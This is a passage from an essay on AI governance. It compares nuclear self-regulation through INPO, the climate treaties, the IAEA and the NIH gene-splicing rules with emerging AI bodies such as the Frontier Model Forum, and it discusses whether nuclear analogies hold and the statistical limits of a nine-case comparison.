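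Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, asked why American nuclear utilities policed one another while banks did not before the crash of 2008. In both industries one reckless firm can ruin careful ones, so shared danger alone doesn't explain the difference. But the public could close every reactor and still get electricity from other sources, whereas no modern economy can do without banks. The government also regulated what utilities earned, which left them less to gain by taking risks.

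Suppose three companies run ferries to an island that also has a bridge. If one company's ferry sinks, the passengers of all three may switch to the bridge, so the two careful companies have good reason to inspect the third. Without a bridge, people have to keep taking ferries, and the careful companies may gain the careless one's customers.

Members also have to notice that they share an interest. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a 1975 change in American law made every reactor owner help pay for a major accident at another owner's plant. That should have given the owners a reason to inspect one another, but they didn't set up an inspectorate until after a reactor meltdown. They would have paid only after an accident, which made the bill easy to ignore. Later they paid premiums in advance to a mutual insurer, and INPO's findings affected how much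 they paid.

### Whether the bodies that ask least last longest

The climate treaties suggest that a body can last longest by requiring as little as possible of its members. Almost every country joined the climate convention, which required little, while several large emitters refused Kyoto's binding limits or abandoned them.

INPO is the hardest case for that view. It sends inspectors into control rooms, grades every plant and has helped push out executives. Jack Devanney, a critic who blogs about nuclear power, writes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. He complains that INPO pursues safety without weighing it against cost. Yet after 47 years every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member.

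*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a standing threat of government action. Leaving INPO would also be expensive, because the utilities' mutual insurer covers only INPO members. The new reactor companies that Camacho found reluctant to join are a useful comparison, since most have no operating plant to insure or lose.

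A body that makes no demands on governments can also disappear quickly, as the six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases did when it stopped meeting after four years. The NIH rules began strict and became easier to follow as evidence came in, which probably helped them last. Low demands make it easier to persuade people to join, but whether they stay depends more on what they would lose by leaving.

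### Checking compliance

An agreement should last longer if each side can see that the other is keeping it. The IAEA can count declared uranium, and INPO's inspectors can watch operators at work. In 1946 neither Washington nor Moscow could check the other without inspections that at least one of them found too intrusive to accept. Doubts about finding hidden warhead workshops later weakened the case for a freeze.

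But the Kyoto Protocol failed even though countries can estimate their carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel records. The NIH, meanwhile, had too few staff to visit laboratories and left most of the checking to universities. Verification seems to matter most between enemies, when one hidden violation could decide a war, and less where cheating is slow or brings little advantage. A government that secretly burned more coal than it reported would not suddenly gain power over its neighbours.

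Verification between enemies depends on more than good methods and a treaty. The inspectors in Iran had both, but they lost access when the bombing began.

### Advice, money and law

Advisory bodies might last because nobody has much reason to fear them. The IPCC has outlived the Kyoto targets, and governments that rejected emission limits continued to approve its reports for decades. But governments can easily ignore advice they had no part in producing, as the members of the advisory group found. Some bodies are also advisory in name only. INPO can only make recommendations, but an insurer and a regulator back them.

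Having its own funding or legal basis should protect an institution after attention fades. The IAEA has a treaty and assessed dues, and INPO has its members' fees. The IPCC is a partial exception because it has survived on voluntary contributions and a small staff. The NIH rules never had their own statute and relied on the agency's control over grants. The Kyoto Protocol was a binding treaty, but its targets expired on schedule.

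This condition is also partly circular when applied to failures, since a body that nobody founded cannot have a budget. Its value is clearer when a hostile government takes office. President Trump ended Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, whereas a country must give a year's notice to leave the climate convention, which continues without it.

### The AI bodies under the same conditions

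No AI system had caused a catastrophe by 2023, so in that respect the alarm was more like the one over recombinant DNA than the one after Three Mile Island. Having a proposal ready made a clear difference in Europe, where negotiators could add a chapter to a draft law. The open letter called for a pause that no one was in place to run, and no leading company paused. The testing institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel give advice and place little burden on the companies, which helps explain how governments could agree to create them.

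It is much less clear that AI companies gain by submitting to a common inspectorate. Trout thinks they do, because one company's disaster could destroy public trust in all of them. But they look more like banks than utilities by Taylor and Wolak's criteria. Nobody regulates their prices, the most successful could earn enormous profits, and Trout acknowledges that American governments of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. A government that thinks it cannot do without AI will find it hard to threaten to shut down the whole industry.

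**Private developers.** Unlike the bomb, which governments owned, the leading AI models belong to companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest computing companies will invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Private ownership doesn't rule out effective inspection, as INPO shows. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studied industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary efforts can help make AI safer.

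The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate for an AI version of INPO. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that every major laboratory except xAI belongs to the forum, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government supervision. The article recommends adding all three, on the model of the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have also each published a plan for independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, though they disagree about how much power Washington should have. Their agreement suggests that they see some benefit in common rules, but publishing a plan is far easier than obeying an inspector.

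*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that AI develops so fast that the systems an audit must assess before release keep changing. Experts also disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine or aviation. Speed is a particular problem for treaties, which take years to amend. It is less of a problem for rules that one agency can revise. For example, the NIH changed its rules repeatedly while gene splicing was developing quickly.

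**Copying.** A thief can copy a trained model and share it, which is impossible with uranium. Some researchers therefore propose controlling the specialised chips used to train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this would be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries monitor, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This comparison supports controlling chips before training, but chip controls would not help much once a dangerous model had leaked. Bacteria also copy themselves, and in 1975 biologists responded by breeding strains that would die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a stolen model useless.

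**Rivalry between states.** The United States and China face some of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan. Each suspects that the other would use an agreement to get ahead, and inspectors checking compliance might also learn secrets. Advisory bodies can operate despite these problems, and companies or national regulators can act without a treaty. An international limit on AI training would need much more trust, or a way to check chips without revealing what they were used for.

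### Whether nuclear analogies help

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, and so are objections to them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objections it records are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device while AI has uses throughout the economy, software is harder to detect than uranium, companies lead AI development, and governments have no shared experience of AI comparable to Hiroshima.

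The historian Röhrlich is also wary of simple analogies, partly because people tend to oversimplify the nuclear side. Most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began, and governments and experts had to negotiate that line. Commentators who contrast AI with the nuclear industry often assume that everybody knew where it was. Her criticism therefore applies to analogies that exaggerate the differences between two technologies as well as their similarities.

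Hatz replies that researchers can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI is very similar. They borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states. They also look for warnings, and it is useful to find that a policy would fail for software because it depended on the physics of uranium. Old proposals also make ambitious new ones easier to discuss. Officials seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines in 1946, so their successors can at least consider international control of AI chips.

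This is a good defence of using analogies to generate questions, but a weak defence of using them to make predictions. If likenesses, differences and failures all count as lessons, no result could show that the analogy was unhelpful. Hatz's selection also favours her conclusion. She included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her 43 works leave out any writer who considered the comparison and found it unhelpful.

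Within those limits, an analogy is most useful when it concerns one particular problem and the relevant circumstances are alike. The Baruch Plan is informative about rival governments that fear inspection, and INPO about companies that share a reputation. Neither helps much with software that anyone can copy, for which recombinant DNA is a closer comparison.

### Nine cases with known endings

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and there are only nine cases, so at least one condition is likely to match most of the outcomes by luck. If somebody filled in the seven columns by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one column matched the outcomes in six or more cases would be about 87%, and the chance that at least one matched all nine would be about 1 in 70.

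The column for members' gains matches all nine cases only if "a little" counts as a yes and the two "disputed" entries count as a no. If those three judgements go the other way, it matches six, which would often happen by chance. Hindsight can also bias the judgements, because anyone who knows that the utilities stayed in INPO will readily find reasons why staying was worthwhile. For INPO, there is at least evidence from the time in what executives said in 1979, but for some of the treaties it is harder to judge the gain separately from the fact that countries joined.

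The nine cases are not independent either. Four involved the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and three are parts of the same effort on climate, so one cause could explain several outcomes. Most of the evidence is American. All the cases were famous enough for historians to write about, so the sample probably leaves out small institutions that failed quietly and alarms that faded before anyone proposed a remedy.

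Better records would solve only part of the problem. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun 1946 with a different Soviet leader or 1979 without a regulator. But researchers could rate each of the new AI bodies on the seven conditions now, before they know the outcomes, and compare the ratings with what has become of those bodies in 2033, when the oldest turn ten.
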